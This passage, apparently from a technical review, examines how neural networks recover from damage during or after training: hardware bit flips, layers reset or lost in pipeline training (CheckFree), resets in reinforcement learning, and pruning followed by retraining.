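peak deviation = largest value of L_faulty(t) − L_clean(t) after the first fault

final deviation = L_faulty(T) − L_clean(T)

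Here L(t) is the loss at step t, and T is the last step. If a fault raises the loss from 3.0 to 5.0 and the final loss is 0.001 above that of the clean run, the peak deviation is 2.0 and the final deviation is 0.001.

The researchers tested two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and NanoChat-GPT-124M. At 1% of training steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers in the output of one computation in one layer. They also repeated the clean runs to measure how much the loss varies without faults. For SmolLM2, the final losses of clean runs differed by less than 0.0005, so even a very small lasting effect would be detectable.

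| Where the fault occurred | Peak deviation | Final deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Values, attention output, MLP | large | mostly fades |
| Queries and keys | modest | among the largest |
| Normalization | large | also among the largest |

A transformer layer updates a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in two stages. The first stage, attention, adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. The second, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. Normalization rescales the vectors before each stage.

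Attention works in four steps:

1. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector.
2. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens it can use, which gives each of them a score.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. The layer averages the values using these weights and adds the result to the token's existing vector.

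Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, and values of 3 and −1. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, so their weighted average is about 2.5. If a fault changes the second value from −1 to −1,000,000, the average becomes about −119,000. This is far larger in magnitude than everything else in the vector, and the loss jumps.

If a fault instead changes a key so that the second score rises from 0 to 1,000, softmax gives the second token a weight of almost exactly 1. The average becomes −1, which is wrong but still within the normal range, because softmax can only change how the values are mixed. Adding this average to the existing vector further reduces the error's relative size, so the loss barely changes.

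But the token has drawn its information from the wrong place, so the gradient and weight update for that step reflect the wrong mixture of information. Xia and colleagues argue that query and key faults alter the course of training in this way without obvious signs, while normalization and later clean steps reduce the effect of the more visible faults.

Their measurements support the first half of this explanation, since the error shrank after softmax and the addition. The second half is more speculative. The layer recomputes queries, keys and values at every step, so a fault in any of them can affect later steps only by changing the weights and the optimizer's running averages. The experiment doesn't show why training corrects one such change more easily than another.

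The pattern held when the researchers made faults ten times rarer, moved them to another layer, or corrupted 1% of each output instead of a fixed number of values. However, the SmolLM2 runs ended only about 800 steps after faults became possible, and more faults occurred during those steps. A large final deviation therefore shows that the damage outlasted the spike, but not that it would persist if training continued much longer.

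Anyone watching only the loss would tend to catch the value and MLP faults, which training largely repairs, but miss the query and key faults.

### Which bits and stages matter

The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position in the number. Bfloat16, a common format in language model training, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and seven for the digits. In a gradient entry of 0.001, flipping a digit bit changes the value by less than half, and flipping the last one changes it by less than 1%. Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies the value by 2¹²⁸, to about 3 × 10³⁵.

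When Altenbernd and colleagues flipped one bit at a time, only flips in the exponent bits measurably affected the loss. Nearly all the harmful faults occurred in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Faults in the forward pass, which computes the model's outputs, sometimes caused brief spikes but rarely changed the final loss.

This seems to conflict with the lasting effect of query and key faults, which also occur in the forward pass. The results may differ because the studies differed in sensitivity. Altenbernd and colleagues compared their results with an ordinary variation of 0.006 between seeds, more than ten times the variation between the clean SmolLM2 runs. They also corrupted far fewer numbers. Some of their faults produced enormous attention scores with little effect on the final loss, which fits the other study.

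Treating hardware errors as single flipped bits is a simplification. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a GPU and found that single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit-flip errors. Faults could also turn numbers into zero, infinity or undefined values.

Gradient clipping limits the damage from a huge gradient by shrinking any gradient longer than a set limit to that limit before the program changes the weights. A corrupted entry may still dominate the step, but the step can't be arbitrarily large. If the gradient's length is infinite, the program multiplies the gradient by zero, and AdamW makes that update using only its average of past gradients.

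Without clipping, one bad gradient can stop training permanently. AdamW divides each update by the square root of its running average of squared gradients. If that average becomes infinite, the update becomes zero, and no later gradient can bring the average back down. Altenbernd and colleagues saw training stall in this way. In Flint's terms, the fault has damaged the engine, and the weights can't recover because gradients no longer change them.

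### Removing an error instead of training through it

Engineers normally respond to hardware errors by trying to find the faulty chip and returning to a checkpoint from before the corruption, rather than relying on further training to repair the damage. A loss spike alone doesn't identify the cause, because bad data or unstable settings can also produce one.

Repeating a training run can help distinguish hardware errors from software bugs. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs from one checkpoint on the same machines. The loss spiked in the first two runs but not in the next two, and later spikes came at different steps. A software bug would usually cause a spike at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware.

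Google's later report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a faster check that immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares results from each device to locate the error. In earlier large runs, finding the faulty machine could take hours, and engineers then had to repeat many steps that might have been corrupted.

Altenbernd and colleagues tested a similar method on three models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Their program monitored the size of AdamW's updates and recomputed the latest step after a sudden change. The recomputed steps had no injected faults, and all three models finished with the same average loss as fault-free runs, to two decimal places. The monitoring slowed training by about 1%.

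## Layers of a trained network reset to their initial values

A network that is accurate after damage and further training may not have repaired anything, because the damaged weights may have mattered so little that its accuracy never fell. To rule this out, researchers have to test the network after the damage but before any more training.

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, ran this test on whole layers of image classifiers. They saved each network's random weights before training. After training, they put one layer back to those values, left the other layers alone and measured the error on new images. They called this re-initialization. Resetting layer i changes the weights from

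(θ₁, …, θᵢ, …, θₙ) to (θ₁, …, θᵢ⁰, …, θₙ)

where θᵢ is the layer's trained weights and θᵢ⁰ is its weights before training. A harsher test, re-randomization, gives the layer fresh random values from the same distribution. Both tests remove everything the layer learned from the data.

A layer is ambient if the network performs about as well after the layer is reset, and critical if it does not. Zhang and colleagues set no numerical threshold because the two kinds of layer differed sharply. Resetting a critical layer could reduce the network's accuracy to chance. The journal version of *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2022) uses "robust" instead of "ambient".

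### Original and fresh random values

The simplest network tested classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using three hidden layers of 256 neurons and an output layer. Only the first layer was critical. Any other single layer could be reset to its initial values with little loss of accuracy. But replacing any layer's values with new random ones reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

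Neither the original nor the fresh random values contain any information about digits, so the difference must come from the rest of the network, which trained alongside the original values. Suppose a neuron starts with a weight of 0.50 on some input and ends training at 0.52. The next layer has trained with an output of about 0.52 when that input is 1. Re-initialization gives 0.50, which is close enough, but a fresh random weight might be −0.40, and ReLU would turn the resulting negative value into zero. The network could therefore lose what the layer had learned and still work, provided the layer kept the random values that the other layers had adapted to.

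### Critical layers in deeper networks

VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 had more critical layers than the digit classifier, again mostly near the input. In ResNets, the critical layers were spread through the network.

A ResNet consists of blocks of a few convolutional layers each, grouped into stages. Zhang and colleagues reset a whole block at a time. The first block of each stage changes the size of the image representation and tends to be more sensitive to resetting than the rest. The averages in the table exclude these first blocks, so they describe the more tolerant part of each network.

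| Network and dataset | Error before reset | Average error with one block reset | Error if these blocks never train |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 11.74% |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 8.87% | 9.21% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.17% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% | 44.36% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 32.78% | 33.84% | 36.03% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42% | 35.75% |

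Resetting a block typically lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the drop was 3.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.4, so some blocks mattered far more than others.

The errors before the reset are high for these architectures because the researchers left out weight decay and batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activity during training. With both, ResNet-152's error on CIFAR-10 was 4.7%. When both were added to ResNet-50, ambient and critical layers still differed clearly. Oddly, though, resetting many layers to their values after one epoch did more harm than resetting them to their initial values. This might be because some layers on CIFAR-10 were further from their initial weights after one epoch than at the end of training, but that explanation fits the ImageNet results less well.

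### Spare capacity

Large networks tolerate re-initialization partly because they have more layers and neurons than an easy task requires. When Zhang and colleagues widened the digit classifier, its upper layers became more tolerant of re-initialization. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, which is harder. Many blocks that small ResNets could do without on CIFAR-10 became sensitive on ImageNet.

Adding noise to the weights instead of resetting them gave a similar result. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) trained identical small networks to tell apart two digits, either an easy pair (0 and 7) or a hard pair (7 and 9). They then added random noise to the weights without retraining, and the networks trained on the easy pair tolerated much more of it. Whether a layer is ambient or critical therefore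 depends on the task as well as the layer's position.

### Residual connections

The second reason applies to ResNets and transformers. Each block has a residual connection, also called a skip connection, which carries the block's input around it and adds it to the block's result:

output = x + F(x)

Here x is the input and F is what the block computes. Suppose one entry of x is 5.0 and the trained block adds 0.3, giving 5.3. After a reset the block might add −0.1, giving 4.9, which is still close to the value the next block received during training. Without the residual connection, the block would have to produce the whole 5.3, and a reset would leave only −0.1.

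This also explains why fresh random values do less harm in ResNets than in the digit classifier. If a block's contribution is small, the particular random values that produce it hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues found that residual blocks that tolerated re-initialization also tolerated re-randomization, whereas the final layer, which has no residual connection, tolerated only re-initialization. In the first block of a stage, the connection transforms the input to fit the new size, so it doesn't carry an exact copy around the block.

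According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Veit and colleagues showed in 2016 that ResNets tolerate the deletion of layers, but convolutional networks without residual connections do not.

### Resetting several layers at once

Resetting all of a network's ambient layers together usually degrades its performance, even though resetting any one of them has little effect. In a digit classifier with five hidden layers, Zhang and colleagues could reset any one layer above the first without much harm, but resetting all of them ruined the network. Resetting every other layer worked much better, so about half of the layers could be reset together. Deep ResNets behaved the same way.

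One would expect this if several layers can do the same job, because the network could then do without any one of them but not all of them. The result also means that adding up the results of single-layer tests would greatly overstate how much of a network is unnecessary.

When researchers gave fresh random weights to one randomly chosen block in each stage of a ResNet with four stages of four blocks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 90.1% to 88.2%. Every block in this modified design had an unaltered residual connection, so none of the replaced blocks was a sensitive first block.

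The outcome also changes if the blocks stay at their random initial values throughout training while the rest of the network trains normally. The last column of the table gives the results when all the listed blocks were frozen this way. For ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10, the error was 9.17%, only 0.6 points above that of the fully trained network, whereas resetting the same blocks together after training did far more damage. The task therefore doesn't require those blocks to learn anything, provided the other layers are trained with them frozen.

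Keeping the untrained blocks in ResNet-152 lowered the error on ImageNet, the harder dataset, but made little difference on CIFAR-10. Removing them before training gave an error of 9.23% on CIFAR-10, about the same as leaving them in place untrained. On ImageNet, the error was 41.5% without the blocks and 35.75% with them.

### Module criticality

How far a layer's weights move during training does not reliably indicate whether the layer is critical. In the digit classifier, Zhang and colleagues saw no clear relation between a layer's distance from its starting weights and the harm done by resetting it. In VGG-16, the layers that tolerated a reset had moved less on average, but some of their individual weights had changed a great deal. ResNet-50 showed only a weak relation.

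Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, proposed a more detailed measure. They treated each layer as a module, so they reset the convolutional layers of a ResNet-18 one at a time instead of resetting whole blocks. Most resets had little effect on the training error, but a few layers were critical. The pattern was similar when they trained with Adam instead of SGD and when they initialized the weights differently.

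Instead of only comparing the two ends, they moved a layer gradually from its trained weights towards its starting weights:

θᵢ(α) = (1 − α)θᵢ⁰ + αθᵢ

At α = 1 the layer has its trained weights, and at α = 0 it is fully reset. The network's error rose steadily along this line. They also added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ at each point, to test whether the layer needed precise values there. If dᵢ is the distance between the layer's starting and trained weights, its module criticality is

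μᵢ = min (αdᵢ/σ)²

The minimum is taken over all α and σ between 0 and 1 that keep the average training error at or below a chosen limit ε. A layer has low criticality if it can tolerate a lot of noise after its weights are moved most of the way back to their initial values.

Suppose two layers have each moved a distance of 10. If the best values for one are α = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, its criticality is (0.2 × 10/0.1)² = 400. If the other has to stay at α = 0.9 and tolerates noise of only σ = 0.02, its criticality is 202,500. A layer that can be fully reset without reaching the error limit has α = 0, so its criticality is zero however far it moved.

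Chatterji and colleagues added up the criticality of each network's layers and used the total to rank nine networks by the gap between their training and test errors. They reasoned that a network fits the training examples less closely if its layers can stay close to their random starting values. On CIFAR-10, the total put 28 of the 36 pairs of networks in the right order, a rank correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.42 for the next best measure. On CIFAR-100, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.33.

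A layer's module criticality is measured with every other layer held fixed. A high value shows that the trained network depends on that layer staying near its trained weights, but further training might find other weights that work equally well, or adjust the other layers to compensate. Neither criticality nor the original reset test measures how easily training can repair the damage.

### Single layers in transformers

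In transformers, too, the first layer is usually the most important. Tran and colleagues re-randomized the MLP weights in a single layer of ViT-Base, an image classifier, and of a 12-layer GPT-2 language model. Damage to the first layer was by far the most harmful, followed by damage to the middle layers and then the later ones. They attributed the models' tolerance of this damage to residual connections and to the small size of the new weights, which keeps a damaged MLP's contribution small.

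Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Without retraining, the altered models typically kept 72 to 95% of the original's prediction accuracy, and deeper models tolerated the changes better. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

Deleting the first layer, or swapping it with the second, ruined the predictions. Lad and colleagues think this layer works almost as an extension of the embedding, the step that turns each token into a vector. Swapping the last two layers also ruined Pythia's predictions but largely preserved GPT-2's. GPT-2 may be more tolerant because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so discourages reliance on any one part. Each of its layers also contains fewer weights, so deleting one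 removes less.

These percentages show how often the altered and original models gave the same top prediction, so even at 95% one prediction in 20 has changed.

### Fine-tuning after a reset

Testing whether a damaged layer recovers requires training after the reset. Tran and colleagues again gave one MLP new random weights, then fine-tuned the model on five text datasets.

| Dataset | Loss before reset | Loss after reset | Loss after fine-tuning |
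|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.372 | 0.645 | 0.428 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.285 | 0.601 | 0.299 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 0.190 | 0.302 | 0.204 |
| enwik8 (Wikipedia text) | 0.968 | 1.305 | 0.951 |
| Penn Treebank (newspaper text) | 4.525 | 6.970 | 4.464 |

Here the reset did significant damage, and further training repaired most or all of it. On the film reviews, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 68.75% and then returned to 87.5%, although the loss stayed somewhat higher than before the reset. On the last two datasets, the loss ended slightly below its original value, but the extra training may explain this, since the comparison doesn't include an undamaged model trained for the same additional time.

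The researchers also measured very low loss barriers between pairs of fine-tuned models that had different random seeds and batch orders, so the different repairs ended in the same region of the loss landscape. They did not measure the barrier between a repaired model and the original, which they would have needed to do to show that the repaired models had returned to the original's region.

### Recovery times for one damaged layer

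In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, Wietrzykowski (2026) timed the recovery of individual layers in SmolLM2-135M, which has 30 layers numbered 0 to 29. Wietrzykowski added Gaussian noise to one layer, with a standard deviation half that of the layer's weights, then trained only that layer for up to 200 steps. A layer counted as recovered when the model's perplexity was within 10% of the undamaged model's 22.6.

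| Damaged layer | Perplexity after noise | Steps to recover | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 18.5 | 0 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 21.2 | 10 | 19.6 |
| 24 | 26.8 | 110 | 19.6 |
| 27 | 27.7 | 130 | 19.8 |
| 23 | 26.5 | 150 | 19.7 |
| 3 | 27.3 | not within 200 | 27.3 |
| 10 | 58.7 | not within 200 | 42.2 |
| 29 | 1,289 | not within 200 | 41.5 |
| 11 | 4,323 | not within 200 | 175.9 |

Six of the 13 layers tested recovered within 200 steps. Two of them, layers 14 and 17, needed no training because the noise had lowered the perplexity. Training repaired layers 23, 24 and 27. Wietrzykowski describes layers 23 and 24 as recovering instantly, but this is true only under a looser limit of 1.5 times the original perplexity, and the noise in those layers never raised perplexity above that limit.

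The amount of initial damage did not fully predict the recovery. Layers 3 and 27 had almost the same perplexity after the noise, but layer 27 recovered while layer 3 showed no net improvement. Layer 29 was damaged far more than layer 10 but finished with about the same perplexity.

Wietrzykowski calls layer 11 practically unrecoverable, which is a stronger claim than the results support. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and the noise raised the loss by about 5.3, of which training removed about 3.2. Training also lasted only 200 steps, which is very little for a language model, so recovery may have continued with more training.

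The recovery times are rough because they come from one small model and a test set of ten sentences. Noise alone improved the score for three of the 13 layers, which suggests that such a small test set can't reliably detect mild damage. For six layers, the model finished with a lower perplexity than the undamaged model, so some of the apparent recovery may come from training on additional text. Wietrzykowski does not state what that text was and did not train an undamaged layer for comparison.

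The study separately ranked layers by importance by replacing each one with the average of its two neighbours. It classed layers 0 and 29 as redundant because it recorded exactly zero harm for them. Those layers have only one neighbour each, so the test probably left them unchanged. Adding noise to layer 29 raised perplexity to 1,289, which suggests that it is not redundant.

Freezing the other layers may also have made recovery harder. In ordinary training, those layers could adjust to the damaged one, as the trained parts of a ResNet adjust to blocks left random. A layer that failed to recover when trained alone might therefore recover if the whole model were training.

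## Layers lost and replaced in the middle of training

Large language models often don't fit on one machine, so engineers split them into stages, each a group of consecutive layers on its own machine. If a machine drops out during training and no other machine holds the same stage, that stage's weights are lost. This is a particular risk on rented "spot" machines, which are cheap because the provider can take them back at any time.

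When a machine fails, the usual remedy is to reload a checkpoint on every machine and repeat the lost steps. In redundant computation, each machine also stores and runs the next machine's stage, so a failure loses no progress, but every step is slower. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) proposed CheckFree in *All is Not Lost*. It has less overhead because it builds a replacement from the neighbouring stages and relies on further training to correct the difference.

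### How CheckFree rebuilds a stage

If stage i is lost, recovery takes four steps:

1. A new machine receives the weights of stages i − 1 and i + 1, along with the squared length of each stage's latest gradient.
2. It fills the missing stage with a weighted average of the two sets of weights.
3. It raises the learning rate for that stage by 10%.
4. Training continues from the current batch.

The weighted average is

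Wᵢ = (ωᵢ₋₁Wᵢ₋₁ + ωᵢ₊₁Wᵢ₊₁) / (ωᵢ₋₁ + ωᵢ₊₁), where ω = ‖∇W‖²

Suppose the gradients of the two neighbours have lengths 0.3 and 0.1. Their squares are 0.09 and 0.01, so the first neighbour counts for 90% of the average and the second for 10%. If a weight is 0.50 in the first and −0.30 in the second, the new stage starts with 0.42. The neighbour with the larger gradient counts for more because it has converged less, and the new stage can take over some of its work. According to *CheckFree*, a summary by Gensyn, the company behind the method, the higher learning rate lasts only a few steps, to help the new stage catch up.

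### Four replacements compared

To choose this formula, Blagoev and colleagues trained a model with 500 million weights on web text. It had 24 layers in six stages, so each failure removed a sixth of the layers. The middle stages failed at a rate of 16% per hour, and the researchers tried four replacements. From slowest to fastest training, these were:

1. new random values
2. a copy of the previous stage
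3. a plain average of the two neighbours
4. the average weighted by squared gradient length

The runs lost stages at the same rate and kept the rest of the network, so they differed only in how they replaced the lost stages. Random values contain nothing the network has learned, while the other three replacements reuse the surviving layers. The speed of recovery therefore depended on how much learned information the surviving layers could provide.

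The reason averaging beats copying is less clear. Blagoev and colleagues note that neighbouring layers of a language model overlap in function. But neighbouring stages have no reason to keep similar neurons in the same positions, so averaging mixes largely unrelated weights. A plain average of such weights is about 30% smaller in magnitude than either original set. The rebuilt layers would then add less to the vector that the residual connections carry past them, and the other layers may tolerate a weak contribution better than a strong one in the wrong place. This can't be the whole explanation, because a weighted average shrinks the weights less than a plain one and still did better. A comparison with a stage that initially contributes nothing would help settle the question.

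### The first and last stages

The first and last stages have only one neighbour each, so there are no two neighbours to average. They are also more specialized than the middle stages, so replacing one with a copy of its neighbour would significantly reduce the model's performance.

An extended version, CheckFree+, prepares for this loss during normal training. For half of the data in each step, it swaps the first two stages with each other, and likewise the last two, so six stages would run in the order 2, 1, 3, 4, 6, 5. Stage 2 therefore learns to do some of stage 1's work, and a copy of it can stand in for stage 1 if stage 1 is lost. The layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens are small enough for neighbouring machines to store exact copies.

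The swapping slows training even when no machine fails. Neither version can recover if two adjacent stages fail together, because each failed stage has then also lost at least one neighbour.

### Delay or lasting harm

The largest test used a model with 1.5 billion weights and a 16% hourly failure rate. After 30,000 steps, the model had higher perplexity on all four kinds of test text than a model trained without failures.

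| Test text | No failures | CheckFree | CheckFree+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (OpenWebText) | 16.07 | 17.59 | 17.07 |
| Books | 13.32 | 14.58 | 13.46 |
| Questions and answers | 19.85 | 21.36 | 20.86 |
| Scientific papers | 12.25 | 13.33 | 12.46 |

On web pages, the differences correspond to about 0.09 in loss for CheckFree and 0.06 for CheckFree+, so the models nearly recovered in loss. Blagoev and colleagues describe the final weights as "drastically different" from those of the run without failures. They did not measure a loss barrier or compare individual predictions, so it is unknown whether the models recovered the same function or returned to the same region of the loss landscape.

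The researchers stopped this run early because of its cost, so the gap could be a delay or permanent damage. The 500-million-weight model provides better evidence because they trained it until its loss reached 2.85, about where it levels off. Dividing the reported training times by the time per step gives the number of steps each method needed, which was about 10,000 without failures.

| Hourly failure rate | CheckFree | CheckFree+ | Reloading checkpoints |
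|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14,500 | 14,000 | 22,000 |
| 10% | 16,000 | 14,500 | 24,500 |
| 16% | 22,000 | 18,000 | 24,800 |

All the runs reached the same loss, so at this model size the failures mostly slowed training. CheckFree+ needed 80% more steps at the highest failure rate. If the same ratio held for the larger model, its 30,000 steps would make only as much progress as about 17,000 steps without failures, and a loss gap of 0.06 would not be surprising.

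The failures may still cause some lasting harm. A run that reaches 2.85 may level off slightly higher than it would have without failures. In the larger model, the failures continued until the end, so the last few stages to be replaced may not have finished recovering. Distinguishing delay from lasting harm would require stopping the failures, training both models further and checking whether the gap closes.

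The table also shows that an inexact repair can save time. Reloading a checkpoint restores an earlier state of the network exactly, but when failures are frequent, the program has to repeat so many steps that it finishes last. At a 5% failure rate, CheckFree+ took 355 hours to reach the target loss, compared with 420 for redundant computation and 558 for checkpoints. At a 16% failure rate, redundant computation was faster, taking 420 hours compared with 461 for CheckFree+.

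### What the convergence proof assumes

*All is Not Lost* includes a proof that training still converges after a replacement. It assumes that the loss is convex, meaning that it has no separate valleys, and that removing layers changes the model by no more than a fixed proportion. The proof then limits how far the repaired model can deviate by the sum of two terms:

O(1/t) + 2‖ω₁fₖ₊₁ + ω₂fₖ₋₁ − fₖ‖²

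The first term shrinks as the number of steps t grows. The second measures the difference between the lost layer fₖ and its replacement, averaged over possible failures and added up over the steps.

This result is weak support for recovery. The proof assumes the rate in the first term instead of deriving it, and the second term doesn't shrink with further training. Like the earlier bound on extra steps, the proof also doesn't cover the most important possibility here, that replacing a layer could send training to a different low-loss region.

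The proof also doesn't match the algorithm, because the formula averages the outputs of the neighbouring layers, while CheckFree averages their weights. The two can give completely different results. For the two-neuron network and its swapped copy, averaging the outputs gives |x| again, while averaging the weights gives zero. The evidence for CheckFree is therefore experimental.

### Restoring layers from saved copies

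A smaller perturbation leaves a much smaller gap. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) saves each layer separately once its accumulated changes exceed a threshold, typically 0.1% of the size of its weights. After a failure, it rebuilds the model from the latest saved copy of each layer and the matching running averages from the optimizer. The layers come from different steps, as in SCAR's partial recovery, but each is close to its state just before the failure.

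They fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion weights and interrupted it at steps 299, 799 and 1,299. After the three recoveries, the loss was within 0.54% of an uninterrupted run's, and the test scores matched. Because the fine-tuning used a low learning rate, the layers had changed little between saves. The proof again assumes a convex loss.

*Leto* (2026) describes a stricter recovery system. It requires the restored run to match a failure-free run at every completed step, on the grounds that small perturbations can steer training to a different optimum without obvious signs. Both approaches are reasonable, because CheckFree aims to reach a low loss as quickly as possible, while *Leto* aims to produce the same network as a failure-free run.

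### Resets that improve the result

Researchers sometimes destroy layers on purpose in reinforcement learning, which trains a network, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, receives rewards, and stores its experiences in a replay buffer so it can keep learning from them.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents can fit their first experiences so closely that they fail to learn from later ones. In an extreme test, they collected 100 experiences from a simulated four-legged robot and updated the agent 100,000 times on those alone. They then resumed normal training, but the agent had not recovered after nearly a million new experiences.

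In a second test, an agent performed poorly because it updated nine times for every new experience. When the researchers gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights, the new agent quickly approached the best possible performance. The first agent had therefore collected enough data to succeed but couldn't learn from it.

Their remedy was to reset some layers to new random values at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. They tested it with three training methods, using SPR for Atari games and SAC and DrQ for controlling simulated robots. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results, with the best settings for each method.

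| Method | What they reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | last of 5 layers | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | whole network | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | last 3 of 7 layers | 569 | 762 |

After a reset, performance fell sharply but often returned within a few thousand steps and then rose above its previous level. SAC kept no trained weights, so its recovery must have come from the stored experiences. When the researchers also emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. In Flint's terms, a reset replaces the object but keeps the buffer, a part of the engine that holds much of what the agent has discovered.

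The trained layers mattered more for SPR, which has to learn to interpret images of the game. Resetting its whole network noticeably reduced its performance. With DrQ, returning the layers to their original random values worked about as well as drawing new ones. The original values worked much better than new ones in Zhang and colleagues' digit classifier, but there the other layers could not adapt after the reset.

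Resets helped only when agents reused their data heavily. With one update per new experience, resets lowered SAC's score from 500 to 401. With 32 updates they raised it from 301 to 651, and with 256 they raised it from 39 to 520. A reset therefore helps only if training without it would end poorly. In those cases, ordinary training doesn't correct the agent's early mistakes, and the much larger perturbation of a reset lets it reach a better result.

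This differs from language model pretraining partly because an agent collects its own data. An agent that performs poorly collects poor data, which makes it harder to improve. The failures in CheckFree don't change the text that the model trains on next.

### Later work on resets

The benefit of resets also depends on the task. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added random errors to simulated robots' observations. Across three tasks, the advantage of resets grew with the size of these errors, although resets brought no improvement on the easiest task. In one difficult setting without resets, the agent's predictions of future reward grew far too large, and training never recovered.

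*AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2025) removed the sudden drop in performance after each reset by training two networks. One acts while the other learns from the same experiences. At regular intervals, AltNet switches their roles and resets the network that had been acting. Averaged over training, this scored about 12% higher than ordinary resets and 38% higher than SAC without resets. Performance declined when the resets stopped after 400,000 steps, so the earlier resets had not moved the agent permanently to a better solution.

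Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, adapted the idea to language models. They first repeated the extreme test by updating a model with about 3 billion weights 200 times on one small batch. Its mathematics score did not recover after training on the rest of the data. Their method regularly moves the weights part of the way back to the model from which fine-tuning began:

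θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

With α = 0.8, for example, each reset removes a fifth of the change since the start. The reset keeps the knowledge from pretraining, which random values would destroy. The full method, which also mixes old and new data and changes the training objective, improved scores on mathematics and general reasoning.

Such a reset can only undo changes made during fine-tuning. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues argue in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) that pretraining itself can be the early experience that limits what a language model learns from later reinforcement learning. If so, moving the weights back towards the pretrained model would not remove that limit.

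## Pruned networks that are trained again

A reset layer can relearn once training resumes. Pruning does more lasting damage because it removes weights, usually by fixing them at zero for the rest of training. Engineers prune trained networks to save memory and computation, then train the remaining weights to regain the lost accuracy.

A pruned network can recover its old loss or function, or return to the same region of weight space, but it can't return to its old weights. It is still a point in the same weight space, with many weights set to zero, so the usual measures still apply.

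### Magnitude pruning and four ways to retrain

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. If a neuron computes 0.9a − 0.6b + 0.02c from three inputs of similar size, dropping 0.02c barely changes its output compared with dropping 0.9a. The mask is a list of ones and zeros that records which weights remain. Sparsity is the share of weights removed. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights wherever they are. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, filters or layers, which speeds up the network on ordinary hardware but gives less choice about what to remove.

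Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, tested four ways to continue training after pruning:

| Method | Weights when retraining starts | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | final values | the last, lowest rate |
| Weight rewinding | values from an earlier checkpoint | the schedule from that checkpoint onwards |
| Learning-rate rewinding | final values | the schedule from an earlier point onwards |
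| Reinitialization | new random values | the whole schedule, plus extra steps |

The experiments used several ResNets and a translation model. After unstructured pruning, reinitialization did worst. Both kinds of rewinding beat fine-tuning when retraining lasted between 25% and 90% of the original training time. Learning-rate rewinding did at least as well as weight rewinding, so the surviving weights don't need to go back to earlier values. Rewinding the weights but keeping the low learning rate gave slightly worse accuracy than fine-tuning. The higher learning rate therefore seems to matter more than the starting values, as long as those values come from the trained network.

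With learning-rate rewinding, ResNet-50 kept its full accuracy of about 76% on ImageNet after losing 83% of its weights. Each of the eight pruning rounds removed 20% of the remaining weights and then retrained the network for as long as the original run.

*Reproducibility Study* (Mikler, 2021) repeated part of the comparison. The unpruned ResNet-110 classified 94.29% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. After losing 89.3% of its weights at once, it recovered to 93.74% with learning-rate rewinding, 93.73% with weight rewinding and 93.32% with fine-tuning. Learning-rate rewinding worked less well on a wider network with 11 million weights, where it reduced accuracy somewhat even when few weights were removed, and the losses built up over repeated rounds of pruning.

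Lightly pruned networks retrained with learning-rate rewinding were often more accurate than the unpruned network. Renda and colleagues compared them with the original network at the end of its normal training, so the gain may come from the extra training the pruned networks received.

After structured pruning, reinitialization roughly matched weight rewinding. Regaining the old accuracy after this kind of pruning is therefore weak evidence that the network has returned to its old solution, because a smaller network that keeps none of the old weight values can reach the same accuracy.

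### The lottery ticket hypothesis

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) proposed that a large, randomly initialized network already contains a much smaller subnetwork that could reach the same accuracy if it trained alone. Such a subnetwork is called a winning ticket because its weights happened to start with suitable values. The method for finding one, iterative magnitude pruning, works backwards from a trained network:

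1. Save a checkpoint at step k. In the original version, k is 0, so the checkpoint holds the random starting weights.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Remove the 20% of remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Rewind the surviving weights to the checkpoint.
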